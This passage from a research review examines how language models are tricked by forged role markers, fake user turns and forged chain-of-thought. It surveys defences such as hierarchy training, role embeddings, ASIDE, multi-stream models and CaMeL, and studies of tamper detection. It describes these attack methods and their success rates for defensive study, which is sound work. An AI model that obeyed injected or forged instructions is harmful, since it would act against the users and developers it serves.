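A little algebra shows why the difference matters. Suppose an attacker plants orders in tool results, disguised as the user's. Let *m* be the share of these that the model attributes to the user, *u* the share it carries out when it believes the user is asking, and *t* the share it carries out when it recognises them as tool text. The attack success rate is then:

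S = m·u + (1 − m)·t

Hierarchy training mainly lowers *t*, the chance that the model follows an injected order whose source it has identified correctly. Suppose a model mistakes the injected order for the user's 60% of the time (*m*), follows orders it attributes to the user 80% of the time (*u*), and has a *t* of 20%. The attack succeeds 56% of the time, with 48 points coming from misreading and 8 from disobedience. Perfect training would bring *t* to zero but leave the attack at 48%, because obeying the hierarchy doesn't help the model recognize a forged order. If the same training also made the model follow every order it attributed to the user, the attack would succeed 60% of the time, more often than before.

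One of the *Model Spec*'s rules even helps this kind of forgery. When two instructions have the same rank, the later one supersedes the earlier one. A fake user message inside a tool result comes after the real user's request, so a model that thinks the message is from the user and applies the rule correctly will follow the fake request instead of the real one.

*When Context Gets Root* (2026) adds that models learn to prefer privileged roles from ordinary training conversations as well as from deliberate hierarchy training. In those conversations, the model nearly always follows the system message, so it learns to trust text under that label. The paper concludes that correct labelling is itself a security requirement. Security models outside AI also depend on correct labels. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*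 (2026) compares the ranking of sources to the "no write up" rule, under which a less trusted source must not alter what a more trusted one controls. In a conventional computer, the operating system tracks each program's rank, whereas a language model has to infer rank from text that the attacker helped to write.

Measurements can sometimes separate the two failures. Edelman and colleagues compared how often the model followed planted orders with how often it followed the same orders from the real user. The ratio would be close to 100% if the model always mistook the source, but also if it obeyed everyone equally. Plain injections help distinguish these cases. In the experiments by Chang and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b almost never followed plain injections but followed about half of those inside forged role markers. A model that obeyed everyone would have followed both kinds. The near-zero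 rate for plain injections suggests that *t* was small, so misreading probably explains most of the forgeries' success, unless the markers also made the order more compelling in some other way.

### Failures without an attacker

A model that recognised its sources and respected their ranking should also handle harmless conflicts correctly. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this with formatting rules in *Control Illusion*. They gave models 100 everyday tasks, such as writing a blog post about a trip to Japan, with one rule in the system message and an opposing rule in the user message. One rule might require at least ten sentences and the other fewer than five. They used six kinds of conflict and tested each rule in both positions, making 1,200 test cases. A program checked which rule each answer satisfied.

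| Model | Followed a single rule with no conflict | Followed the system's rule in a conflict | Same, when the system message insisted on its rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 86.4% | 10.1% | 11.8% |
| Llama, 8B | 80.3% | 6.8% | 10.8% |
| Llama, 70B | 89.9% | 14.2% | 31.7% |
| Claude | 84.2% | 20.3% | 32.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4% | 42.7% | 49.4% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 47.0% | 63.8% |

*Results for the short version of the prompts.*

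The models could follow each rule on its own, but when two rules conflicted, they seldom gave priority to the one in the system message. Some failures were answers that mixed the two formats, which counted as following neither rule. The models also had preferences, such as favouring one rule of a pair wherever it appeared. They rarely mentioned the conflict. GPT-4o mentioned it in 12% of cases, and in those it followed the system's rule about half the time and almost never followed only the user's. Llama 70B mentioned it in 20% of cases but then followed the user's rule somewhat more often than the system's, so noticing a conflict didn't ensure that the model resolved it correctly. Laddha and colleagues studied more recent open-weight models and found that when a reply followed one of two conflicting lines, it flagged or hedged the conflict at most 2.92% of the time.

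All six models in the table are now old. *How Language Models Choose Sides* covers eight open-weight models, some from 2026, and 41 pairs of conflicting rules. Every model followed a rule at least 94% of the time when nothing opposed it. When two rules conflicted, the models followed the system's rule between 10% and 96% of the time, so some models now do this well.

To isolate the effect of the system role, the researchers also put both rules in one user message and measured how often the model followed the first. They then subtracted that rate from the rate at which it followed the same rule in a system message. Using the system role added 45 percentage points on Gemma-4-31B, 20 on gpt-oss-20b and 19 on Gemma-4-E4B. It made almost no difference on two other Gemma models. One of these, Gemma-3-27B, has no separate system role, and its template adds the developer's text to the user's message.

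On Qwen2.5-7B and two Llama models, using the system role lowered compliance by 15 to 29 points. These models may detect the system role and rank it wrongly, since a model that couldn't detect roles at all should show no difference. But using the system role also splits one message into two, and that boundary alone could cause the drop, given the effect Laddha and colleagues found when they separated conflicting lines.

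### What the model represents when it disobeys

Llama-3.1-8B followed the system's rule in only 10% of conflicts, which made it useful for studying what happens inside a model during a conflict. The best probe of its activations predicted which instruction the model would follow with 97% accuracy, but much of that accuracy could come from features of the prompt. A classifier given only the type of conflict, the style of each instruction and where each rule appeared reached 80%. The remaining 17 points suggest that the activations carry information about the choice beyond these features.

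The steering experiment is more useful evidence on whether the model has a signal for who gave an instruction, as distinct from one for which instruction will win. The researchers averaged probe directions from four types of conflict and added the result to the model's activations at layer 12 while it wrote. Among coherent answers, the share that followed the system's rule rose from 13.2% to 53.0%. No direction from a single type of conflict came close at the setting where the researchers compared them, and the direction that best separated the outcomes reached only 15.6%.

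They tested each pair of rules both ways round. If the added direction merely made the model favour bulleted lists, it would raise compliance when the system asked for bullets and lower it when the system asked for numbers. However, for lists and for opening greetings, compliance was above 65% both ways. The model therefore seems to have had information about which rule came from the system message but normally followed the other one, which looks more like disobedience than misreading.

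Steering worked only one way for the other two types of conflict, JSON against plain text and past against present tense, which a simple preference for one format could explain. The system message also always came first, so the steering direction might represent "follow the earlier instruction" rather than roles. The experiment covered one model and harmless formatting rules, and neither side imitated the other. It suggests that some hierarchy failures are failures to obey, which further training could plausibly fix. It has little bearing on forged reasoning, where evidence from role probes suggests that models misread the text's role.

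### Have models memorised the attacks?

Hierarchy training has clearly made models more resistant to attacks, but Ye and colleagues argue that much of this resistance doesn't come from recognising sources. Suppose an agent reads a web page containing a hidden order to send a password file to a stranger, and ignores the order. It may have recognised the page as tool text, in which case it should also ignore other orders there, however they are worded. Or it may have learned that requests for password files are usually attacks. Ye and colleagues call the first role perception and the second attack memorisation, and they expect memorisation to fail on unfamiliar attacks.

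*The Illusion of Role Separation*, by Wang, Jiang and colleagues, found that if training always pairs a role with the same kind of task, a model can get every example right by recognising the task, without using the role. OpenAI's first training set left some room for this shortcut. In its published example of a closed task, the system message asks for the verbs in a text and the user message contains the attack, so the sentence that looks like an attack is always the one to ignore. The aligned examples make the shortcut less reliable because they spread legitimate instructions across the ranks.

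Ye and colleagues also cite the formatting conflicts. These fit their account because a harmless rule about sentence length doesn't resemble any known attack, so a model that resists only familiar attacks wouldn't resist it. But a model could also fail the same test if it identified both sources correctly and didn't follow the ranking, as Llama-3.1-8B may have done.

Ye and colleagues' other evidence comes from adaptive attacks, in which the attacker studies the defence and keeps revising the attempt until it works. A fixed benchmark can't test this, because its attacks were written before the defence existed. They cite Nasr and colleagues (2025), who found that human attackers routinely reach 100% success against models with near-perfect benchmark scores. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model can resist a determined attacker, but these results don't establish memorisation.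 A model that judged roles by writing style would also do well against clumsy attacks and fail against someone who kept improving the imitation.

A third possibility, besides perception and memorisation, is that a model learns to ignore instructions that don't serve the user's task. This would work against new wordings without the model having to identify the source. The *Model Spec* similarly tells models to ignore tool instructions that are clearly unrelated to the task. Learning this would help explain why the first hierarchy training also improved resistance to kinds of attack it hadn't included. Forged reasoning could still defeat this approach by misstating what the task requires.

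### Training a model to ignore instructions in data

Models might learn a simpler rule more easily than a ranking. StruQ, a 2024 method by Chen, Piet and colleagues, separates the developer's instruction from the data and trains the model to ignore every instruction in the data. SecAlign, a later related method, uses inputs that contain an injected instruction and trains the model to prefer an answer that follows the developer's instruction over one that follows the injected instruction.

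This is a serious reply to the objection that models only memorise. If the same sentence is an instruction in one part of the input and data in another, the model can't succeed by judging the words alone and has to use something about the sentence's position. But it may rely on an unreliable sign of the source, such as how early the sentence appears or whether anything that looks like a marker comes before it. If the toy model that Edelman and colleagues analysed is a good guide, training examples would have to include convincing imitations of markers to teach the model to tell them from real ones.

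The rule is also too strict for many agents. Wallace and colleagues distinguished their method from StruQ because they wanted models to follow lower-ranked instructions that fit the task. OpenAI went further in October 2025, clarifying that a model may treat some tool results as having implicit authority. A user who asks a coding agent to add a feature normally expects it to follow the project's own instruction files. Under the *Model Spec*, a model should consider how much control the user has over a source, so a file in the current project deserves more trust than one in a downloads folder, and a random web page deserves none. A model that correctly identifies a passage as tool text must still decide whether the user would want it to follow the instructions there.

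OpenAI's guidance advises developers to put untrusted text in marked blocks or structured formats, because otherwise it may be "extremely difficult" for a model to separate malicious instructions from the developer's. When the source of an instruction is unclear, the model is supposed to ask the user before doing anything that could cause harm. In one example, a user pastes in an article that ends with a request to search their email for social security numbers and forward them, and the model asks whether the user really wants this. The user's answer is evidence from outside the text, but the model asks only when it has doubts, so it won't ask about a good forgery.

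### Newer training data

Recent work has made this training more precise. The gravity-weighted method trains a five-level ranking and penalises more serious violations more heavily. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) uses pairs of text-processing instructions, each of which a short program can carry out. Running both programs gives one answer that obeys the higher-ranked instruction and one that obeys the lower, so the training pair doesn't depend on another model's judgement.

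*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, reports the most relevant results from a developer. It describes a dataset for reinforcement learning designed to avoid several problems with earlier training. A model may fail a test because it can't do the task, and this looks like a failure to respect the ranking. It may also learn to refuse too much, since refusing is an easy way to avoid obeying the wrong source. A program can check the answers to the dataset's tasks, and the training generates new attacks as the model learns.

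After this training, GPT-5-Mini's average robustness across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, while helpfulness improved on general safety tests and other abilities hardly changed. The benchmarks included unfamiliar kinds of test and attacks by human red-teamers, so memorising a fixed list of attacks probably doesn't explain the whole gain. The model also reached the top of an internal test of injections against agents, but the attacks in that test couldn't adapt to the new defence.

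Even with an average of 94.1%, a persistent attacker could still succeed. If each attempt had an independent 5.9% chance of success, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in twelve attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who learns from each failure may do better.

A model can learn to rank its sources well and still give an impostor the user's rank, so its average robustness doesn't measure how it handles a convincing impersonation. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, the same month Guo and colleagues published their results. In tests by Edelman and colleagues, GPT-5.4 obeyed forged user messages almost as often as real ones. The two groups used different models and different tests, so their results don't contradict each other.

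## Can a model's architecture keep each source in a separate channel?

Hierarchy training can teach a model to distrust a sentence without teaching it to check where the sentence came from. *The Illusion of Role Separation* describes a test of this on GPT-3.5, fine-tuned on data modelled on OpenAI's first hierarchy training. The system message told the model to refuse certain requests, and the researchers added an order to ignore that constraint. When the order came from the user, the model refused 99.8% of the time, as it should. When the order was part of the system message, which has the authority to lift its own constraint, the model still refused 99.2% of the time. Before fine-tuning, it refused 100% of the time when the order came from the user and 74% when it was in the system message, so it had been more sensitive to the source.

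Several groups have therefore changed how the model receives its input. The serving software assembles the conversation, so it knows which text came from the user and which from a web page. With an ordinary model, the software can pass on this information only through the markers at the edges of each message. With channel separation, it sends the token ids along with a second list that gives the source of each token. Someone who controls a web page can still write a perfect imitation of a role marker on it, but everything on the page reaches the model labelled as tool text.

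An outsider can't forge this label, but the model may learn to rely on other cues instead, as Edelman and colleagues found with genuine special tokens. Much of the work on channel separation is about making the label harder for the model to ignore.

### Adding a role vector to every token

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, made one of the smallest changes. They add to each token's embedding a second learned vector that depends only on the token's role:

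x = e(token) + r(role)

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, and the embedding of "send" was (0.8, −0.3). If the model added (0.1, 0.5) to the embeddings of user text and (−0.4, 0.2) to those of data, "send" would enter the model as (0.9, 0.2) in a user's request and as (0.4, −0.1) on a web page. An ordinary model would receive (0.8, −0.3) both times and have to infer the source from the surrounding text.

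The method uses four roles: system, user, data and the model's output. In a model that represents each token with 4,096 numbers, the four roles add 16,384 parameters, a negligible amount. Wu and colleagues argue that role markers are too sparse for long inputs, because a sentence in the middle of a novel may be thousands of tokens from the nearest marker. Edelman and colleagues note that Panickssery and Ackerman also proposed role embeddings in January 2025.

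Wu and colleagues tested this idea by fine-tuning Llama-2-13B on ordinary instructions, with and without role vectors. They then added an order at the end of the data to print the word "hacked". Averaged over four kinds of attack, the success rate fell from 49% with special markers alone to 34% with role vectors added. The strongest attack first forged a reply to the real request, so that the planted order looked like the next turn. Its success rate fell from 93% to 60%. On AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, the two models scored within a point of each other.

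Training on examples of attacks did much more than role vectors against familiar attacks, cutting their average success rate to below 1% by itself. Role vectors were more useful when the researchers changed the attack by planting the order at both the beginning and end of the data, reducing its success rate from 17% to 10% in models trained on attacks. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives limited protection against attackers who adapt to it.

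This design has no separate vector for reasoning. Reasoning would share the output vector with the model's answers, and that vector would still distinguish it from forged reasoning in a user message or on a web page. Wu and colleagues didn't test that case, and they used only single-turn conversations. They note that developers can add roles, for example by separating tool results from web pages, so a vector for reasoning would be a simple extension.

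### Rotating the data

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, make a larger change to the embeddings and use only two roles, instruction and data. Instruction tokens keep their usual embeddings. For data tokens, the model splits the embedding into pairs of numbers and turns each pair by 90 degrees:

(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, …) → (−x₂, x₁, −x₄, x₃, …)

The embedding of "send" from the earlier example, (0.8, −0.3), becomes (0.3, 0.8) when the word appears in data. The new vector has the same length but is at right angles to the old one. The rotation is fixed, so it adds no parameters, and the model learns during fine-tuning what rotated tokens mean. In tests of eight angles between 22.5 and 180 degrees on Qwen3-8B, 90 degrees separated instructions from data best.

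Zverev and colleagues converted six base models this way and fine-tuned them on about 52,000 ordinary instructions, with no examples of attacks. Their comparison models had the same training and used special markers and a prompt explaining which part was data. They measured separation by inserting an unrelated instruction into either the instruction part or the data part of the input. A model scores well if it follows the inserted instruction in the instruction part and ignores it in the data part. ASIDE raised this score by 12 to 44 percentage points.

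The effect on attacks varied much more between models.

| Model | Orders hidden in emails, tables and web pages | Orders to print "hacked" | Followed legitimate instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 19.0% → 4.8% | 44.3% → 43.7% | 38.8% → 39.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 15.8% → 3.0% | 45.3% → 31.4% | 60.3% → 61.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.6% → 4.1% | 43.3% → 41.3% | 70.3% → 63.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.3% → 14.5% | 60.3% → 34.7% | 71.7% → 72.6% |
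| Qwen3 8B | 10.2% → 2.8% | 47.0% → 8.1% | 58.9% → 66.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 11.1% → 0.5% | 33.4% → 9.6% | 45.0% → 25.3% |

*Each cell gives the ordinary model first and the ASIDE model second. The first two columns are attack success rates.*

ASIDE nearly eliminated some attacks on Mistral 7B but had little effect on the "hacked" orders on two of the Llama models. The 47.0% figure for ordinary Qwen3 8B is also unreliable because it varied widely between training runs. Llama 3.1 8B lost seven points on one test of ordinary ability and nearly three on AlpacaEval, yet Zverev and colleagues describe the loss of ability as minor on every model except Mistral 7B. They attribute Mistral 7B's result to the first test being brittle.

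The best evidence that the models use the rotation comes from an experiment that changed the label but kept the words. The researchers ran an ASIDE model twice on 1,000 inputs that had an instruction planted in the data. On the second run, they gave the planted words the unrotated embeddings used for instructions, and the model carried out the planted instruction almost twice as often. Forged reasoning still lacks this kind of causal test. The label is only one influence, though, because the model also followed some planted instructions that were correctly labeled as data.

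ASIDE was designed for software such as an email client, where the user's request is always an instruction and the emails are always data. It would rotate forged reasoning in an email, whatever its style. But if a user pastes forged reasoning into a request, ASIDE leaves it unrotated, because the whole request counts as instruction. ASIDE doesn't separate the user's words from the model's own, so it offers no obvious help against that version of CoT Forgery. Zverev and colleagues suggest that further rotations could represent more roles, but leave this to later work.

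### Leaving gaps between messages

A model also receives a position number for every token, and the software can change these numbers without changing the words. *The Illusion of Role Separation* separates system text from user text by skipping *d* position numbers between them. If the last system token is at position *k*, the first user token gets position *k* + 1 + *d* instead of *k* + 1. With *d* = 512, a system message that ends at position 7 is followed by a user message that starts at position 520. Numbering within each message stays consecutive, so the model can still follow the word order.

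This was a response to the shortcut in which models treat whatever comes first as the privileged instruction. In one test, a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B had to check a user message for a password and ignore any orders in the message. It always succeeded when the system message contained only that task, but less than half the time when a few harmless general sentences came before the task.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on about 2,300 harmless examples, with and without the gap, and tested them on attacks collected from online games. When attacks tried to extract the system message, Llama resisted 33% without the gap and 62% with it, and Gemma resisted 70% without it and 92% with it. The gap helped less when attacks tried to make the model grant access without the password. Llama's resistance rose from 33% to 37%, and Gemma's from 37% to 50%. Llama also got slightly worse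 at resisting one of the easier attacks. As an alternative, the researchers tried training the special markers' embeddings more heavily, but this made little difference.

The gap lowered the Llama model's accuracy on ordinary password checks by one or two points and didn't reduce the quality of its general answers. But a gap is a weaker label than a role vector, because it marks a change between two messages without identifying the role of either. Tokens within any long message can also be hundreds of positions apart. The experiments covered only system and user text. An agent's conversation, where tool results and reasoning alternate many times, would need either many gaps or a different spacing for each role.

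### Repeating the label in later layers

Role vectors and rotations enter at the first layer, and dozens of later layers may dilute them. Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, suspect that this limits how well a model can distinguish tokens of different ranks. They add a trained vector for each token's rank inside the network, with separate vectors for different layers, so that later layers don't depend on what earlier ones preserve.

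Measurements from the ASIDE experiments support their suspicion, at least for simple role vectors. Zverev and colleagues trained probes to tell instructions from data at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B. With role vectors, the probes were perfect at the first layer, where the label had just been added, but in later layers they did little better than on an ordinary model. With the rotation, they stayed more accurate throughout. The team also found that role vectors hardly changed average attack success, contrary to Wu and colleagues' results. The two teams fine-tuned on different versions of the same instruction set, which may explain some of the disagreement.

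Kariyappa and Suh tested their method against gradient-based attacks, in which the attacker uses the model's weights to search for the most effective wording. These attacks are harder to resist than a fixed list of injections. Compared with the best earlier methods, theirs reduced attack success by a factor of 1.6 to 9.2 without a significant loss of ordinary ability. If an attack worked 60% of the time against an earlier method, it would still work about 38% of the time at the lower end of that range and about 7% at the upper end.

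This method labels each token with its privilege level. That suits ranking instructions, but a label meant to protect reasoning would have to show who wrote each token.

### Giving each role its own stream

Su, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stream LLMs*, replace the single stream with a format like a table, which has one column for each role, such as the user, the model's thinking and its answer. Each row is one step of computation. At every step, the software places the next incoming token in each input column, and the model predicts the next token for each output column. When processing a token, the model can use everything in earlier rows, across all columns. Each column has its own position count and its own learned vector, which is a form of role embedding.

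The format is mainly meant to save time, because the model can start thinking before the user finishes typing. But it could also help a model recognise its own reasoning. Normally only the model's predictions go into the thinking column, so a token's presence there would be good evidence that the model wrote it. A forged passage in a web page would stay in an input column, however closely it resembled the model's style. A token's column would be weaker evidence if the software let someone prefill the thinking column.

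Su and colleagues tested security on a simpler version with three streams, for system, user and assistant text, and none for thinking. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B on ordinary instructions in this format and compared them with versions that received the same text in a single stream. The success rate of attacks that planted orders at the end of the data fell from 76.0% to 42.2% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 80.7% to 41.9% on Qwen3-4B. The success rate of attempts to trick the model into granting access fell by 21 and 27 points. On Gandalf, a game in which the attacker tries to extract a password, attacks still succeeded about 96% of the time on both models.

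Part of the improvement may come from comparison with a weak baseline. In the ASIDE experiments, the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B had special markers and a prompt explaining them, and it followed 60.3% of similar planted orders, compared with 76.0% for the baseline here.

The format did little harm to the models' ordinary abilities. Qwen2.5-7B followed instructions about as well with three streams as with one, and Qwen3-4B did better. In separate tests of mathematics, logic and reading comprehension on two small models, accuracy never fell more than about a point below that of a single-stream model with similar training. The researchers also trained a 27-billion-parameter model with eight streams for internal thinking, but they used it to study whether outsiders could monitor its thoughts and didn't test it against attacks. They caution that their models are small and had very little training in the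 new format compared with commercial ones. Developers would have to redo much of a model's later training to adopt the format, whereas a role vector fits into the existing process.

### Do the labels hold against forged markers?

Edelman and colleagues criticise role embeddings, position gaps and separate streams because the researchers didn't test them against forged special tokens. Some tests did include forged turns. The attack that Wu and colleagues found hardest to stop used a fake reply followed by a fake instruction, and Zverev and colleagues used a similar attack. But these forgeries used plain headings, whereas the most successful impersonations of users also copy the chat template's markers.

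Yang and colleagues, who developed nameless tokenization to keep outsiders from writing reserved ids, ran part of the missing test. They took three models that earlier researchers had released, all with the same base model and instruction data: an ordinary model, one with role vectors and one with ASIDE. They attacked each model twice, once when it used a standard tokenizer and once when it used nameless tokenization.

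| | Ordinary model | Role vectors | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no attack | 86.1% / 86.1% | 85.1% / 85.5% | 74.7% / 74.7% |
| Injection with no marker | 7.4% / 7.4% | 15.5% / 15.5% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| Misspelled markers | 74.0% / 74.0% | 5.4% / 5.4% | 0.3% / 0.3% |
| Forged user turn | 61.1% / 60.8% | 26.0% / 2.0% | 0.0% / 0.3% |
| Forged system turn | 98.0% / 66.6% | 20.6% / 63.2% | 0.0% / 0.0% |

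*The first figure in each cell is for the standard tokenizer and the second for nameless tokenization. All rows after the first are attack success rates.*

ASIDE blocked almost all the attacks, even when the forged markers had the genuine reserved ids. This may be because genuine markers always had unrotated embeddings during training. A forged marker inside the data has a rotated embedding, so the model receives a different input even though the id is correct.

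The ASIDE model was also 11.4 points less accurate on ordinary tasks, a much larger loss than the original ASIDE experiments would suggest for most models. It may have followed fewer planted instructions partly because it was worse at following instructions in general, but that can't explain much of the drop from 98.0% to zero, since it still got three-quarters of its ordinary tasks right.

Role vectors lowered the score by only one point but gave much less reliable protection. The plain injection succeeded twice as often as on the ordinary model. Yang and colleagues conclude that nameless tokenization adds nothing after separation training, but in their own results for the role-vector model, it almost stopped forged user turns from working and tripled the success of forged system turns. It also made forged system turns more successful on some ordinary models.

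These attacks used a short, blunt command, which is less convincing than the exchanges Edelman and colleagues forged. The attacks were also fixed, whereas an attacker who knew about the rotation could search for wordings that worked despite it. The comparison leaves out position gaps and separate streams, and none of the attacks used forged reasoning.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

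All of these designs still give untrusted text to the model that decides what to do, and rely on that model to treat the text according to its label. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates the sources with ordinary software outside the model. One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program that calls the necessary tools. A second model extracts information from untrusted text but can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from.

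Suppose a user asks an agent to look up the library's closing time and email it to a friend. The first model writes a three-step program that fetches the page, extracts the closing time and sends it to the friend's address. A comment on the page may contain a forged user message or convincing reasoning, but the first model never reads it. Even if the comment completely fools the second model, that model can't add a step that sends a file to someone else.

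The attacker can still influence the data that the program handles. The comment could make the second model report the wrong closing time, and CaMeL would pass on the error. If the program took the recipient's address from the page, the attacker could also try to replace that address. CaMeL therefore checks each tool call against a policy before running it, and a policy might block an email whose recipient came from an untrusted page. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts these checks with a sandbox, which restricts what a program may connect to. A sandbox that allows email would also let an attacker send private data out in a plausible-looking message.

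The protection against new actions depends on the interpreter and the policies being correct, not on either model recognising a forgery. *Operationalizing CaMeL* identifies a weakness in writing the programs in a restricted form of Python. Python decides the types of its data as it runs and lets errors redirect a program, which makes it hard to prove in advance where information can flow. The paper recommends a purpose-built language with simple conditions and loops that must end.

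CaMeL gives up much of the flexibility that makes agents useful. An agent that has to follow the installation steps on a web page can't write its whole program before reading them. Someone also has to decide in advance which uses of untrusted data are acceptable. CaMeL also treats everything in the user's request as trusted, so if a user pastes in forged reasoning, it goes directly to the model that writes the program. CaMeL does nothing to help that model recognise the forgery.

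## Can models notice that their own reasoning has been altered?

Source labels and genuine role markers can expose forged reasoning only when it comes from outside, in a web page or a user's message. They can't help if someone edits the model's real reasoning block, because the markers and labels there are still correct.

Many people who edit a model's reasoning mean no harm. A developer may give a weaker model a stronger model's reasoning, or cut steps that lead towards an unsafe answer. Safety evaluators write the beginning of a misdeed into a model's turn to see whether the model continues it, and their results may mislead them if the model notices the edit.

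Since the model keeps no record of what it wrote, it has to detect any alteration from the text itself. It might notice that a step doesn't follow from the one before, or that the wording isn't like its own. It also predicts each next token as it reads, even in text someone else supplied, so it might notice that a word differs from the one it predicted.

### Six edits to a chain of thought

*Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes an informal 2025 study by Cywiński and colleagues as the only earlier study of this question. They edited the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b on mathematics problems. The models rarely flagged the edits, but were more likely to notice those that contradicted an instruction or affected a decision.

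Napa and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B on science questions, a broad multiple-choice exam and competition mathematics. They edited the models' reasoning traces in six ways: inserting an irrelevant sentence about the Amazon rainforest, deleting one step, deleting the second half, paraphrasing one step, paraphrasing the entire trace, or replacing it with another model's reasoning about the same problem.

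To measure detection, the researchers edited half of the traces, so a model that always called its reasoning untouched would score 50%. In the alerted condition, they told the model that someone had access to its chain of thought and might or might not have changed it. In the unalerted condition, they gave no warning, and the models never mentioned that half of a trace was missing or that a trace had been replaced. The researchers dropped the unalerted condition after early runs and used the warning from then on.

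Even with the warning, accuracy was usually only a little above 50%, and often not distinguishable from chance. On the science questions and the exam, most results were no better than chance even when the second half of the trace, including the conclusion, had been deleted. Replacing the whole trace with another model's was about as hard to detect. The models did no better when the researchers gave them half a trace to continue and asked them to point out any changes as they reasoned.

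The researchers then tested whether models detect changes to their own reasoning better than changes to another model's. They gave each model a trace from a different model, told it so, and asked whether anyone had altered the trace. On the exam questions, no model did significantly better with its own traces than with another model's, and two did slightly worse. Napa and colleagues conclude that the models relied on a general ability to spot abnormal reasoning rather than any special knowledge of their own.

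That comparison used only the deleted half and the irrelevant sentence, and a model could catch either without knowing its own style. The replaced trace tests self-recognition better because all of it comes from another model, and the models mostly failed that test too. But a model may respond to its own style even if it can't recognize that style as its own. In experiments by Illendula and colleagues, MiniMax-M2.5 obeyed planted text more than twice as often when the text copied the model's own reasoning instead of another model's.

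Finding the edit was harder still. The researchers changed one step in every trace, told the models what kind of change to look for, and asked where it was. On the exam questions, the models located deleted and paraphrased steps less than 10% of the time. They located the rainforest sentence more often, from 42.5% of the time for gpt-oss-120b to 89.5% for Qwen3-235B.

An attacker has no reason to insert irrelevant text, such as a sentence about rainforests. When the researchers repeated the detection test with a sentence that was relevant to the problem but didn't follow from the previous step, accuracy fell well below 50%. This result is a better guide to whether models would notice a forged conclusion that a request is permissible, because that conclusion would also be relevant to the reasoning around it.

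When the models detected a change, they did so by noticing irregularities in the text. Kimi K2.5 inferred a deletion because the reasoning went through the answer options in order and skipped one. It caught a paraphrase because the sentence broke a pattern that all the surrounding sentences followed. Qwen3-235B caught a replaced trace because the letters of the answer options were wrong. A careful human editor could have found all three changes without knowing who wrote the text.

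### Planting a preference the model doesn't hold

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) obtained more positive results with a different method in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They tested whether a model can tell its own past output from text that someone has put in its turn, an ability they call prefill awareness. Harmful text would have confused the test, because a model might reject it for being harmful without suspecting that anyone had planted it.

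They therefore wrote 1,527 trivial questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters. They asked each model every question in seven wordings and kept only those where it gave the same answer all seven times. For Claude Opus 4.5, that left 652 questions. The researchers could then plant text arguing for either the model's usual choice or the other one, in three places:

- **Reasoning:** a few sentences of deliberation that lean towards one option and break off mid-sentence, so that the model has to continue them.
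- **Direct answer:** about the first 25 words of a reply that commits to one option.
- **Past round:** a complete earlier answer, after which the user asks for a final choice.

The researchers measured detection and resistance. A model detected tampering if it answered "not me" when later asked whether someone had inserted any of its earlier text. It had to answer immediately, without reasoning. A model resisted if its final choice differed from the one the planted text supported, whether or not it mentioned tampering.

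Because a suspicious model could score well on detection by disowning everything, the researchers report balanced accuracy:

Balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of planted text flagged + share of genuine text accepted)

When the planted reasoning opposed its preference, Claude Opus 4.5 detected it with a balanced accuracy of 67.6%, which is the average of its accuracy on planted and genuine text. It never flagged its genuine text as planted, so it must have flagged about 35% of the planted reasoning. It resisted the planted reasoning 48.6% of the time. Four of the other seven models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3) detected almost none of the planted reasoning.

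Accuracy depended heavily on the wording of the question. With the strongest prompt tested, Claude Opus 4.5 detected 95% of planted reasoning. Letting the model think before it answered helped, as did explaining how prefill works and what signs to look for. Asking only whether the model had written every word lowered its accuracy in every condition.

A warning in the system prompt, given before the model replied, also raised detection by 24 to 28 percentage points and resistance by 17 to 45 points, whereas a similar warning barely affected CoT Forgery. But in the past-round condition, the warning made the model move away from its own untampered answer more often, with the rate rising from 1% to 12%.

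Models rarely mention tampering unless asked about it. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced one assistant message in ordinary conversations with text from another source and tested 14 models. When they asked the models how likely a particular message was to have come from elsewhere, Claude Opus 4.6 scored the replaced message higher than a genuine one about 80% of the time. GPT-4o and two smaller OpenAI models did worse than chance. When the researchers only asked the models to continue the conversation, fewer than 1% of any model's replies mentioned tampering.

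### Detecting and resisting are separate abilities

Across all eight models, resisting planted text was almost uncorrelated with recognising it as foreign (r = 0.08). Claude Opus 4.5 often did one without the other when the text opposed its preference.

| Where the planted text was | Flagged it but followed it | Resisted it without flagging it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| Direct answer | 28% | 12% |
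| Past round | 4% | 28% |

To find out why, Wang and colleagues varied the style and stance of the planted text separately. They had other models rephrase the text while keeping its arguments, and they compared text that opposed the model's preference with text that supported it. The table shows how much each change multiplied the odds of detection and of resistance, where 1 means no effect.

| Model | Another model's style: detection | Another model's style: resistance | Opposing stance: detection | Opposing stance: resistance |
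|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 32.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.7 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 16.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.7 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 6.5 |
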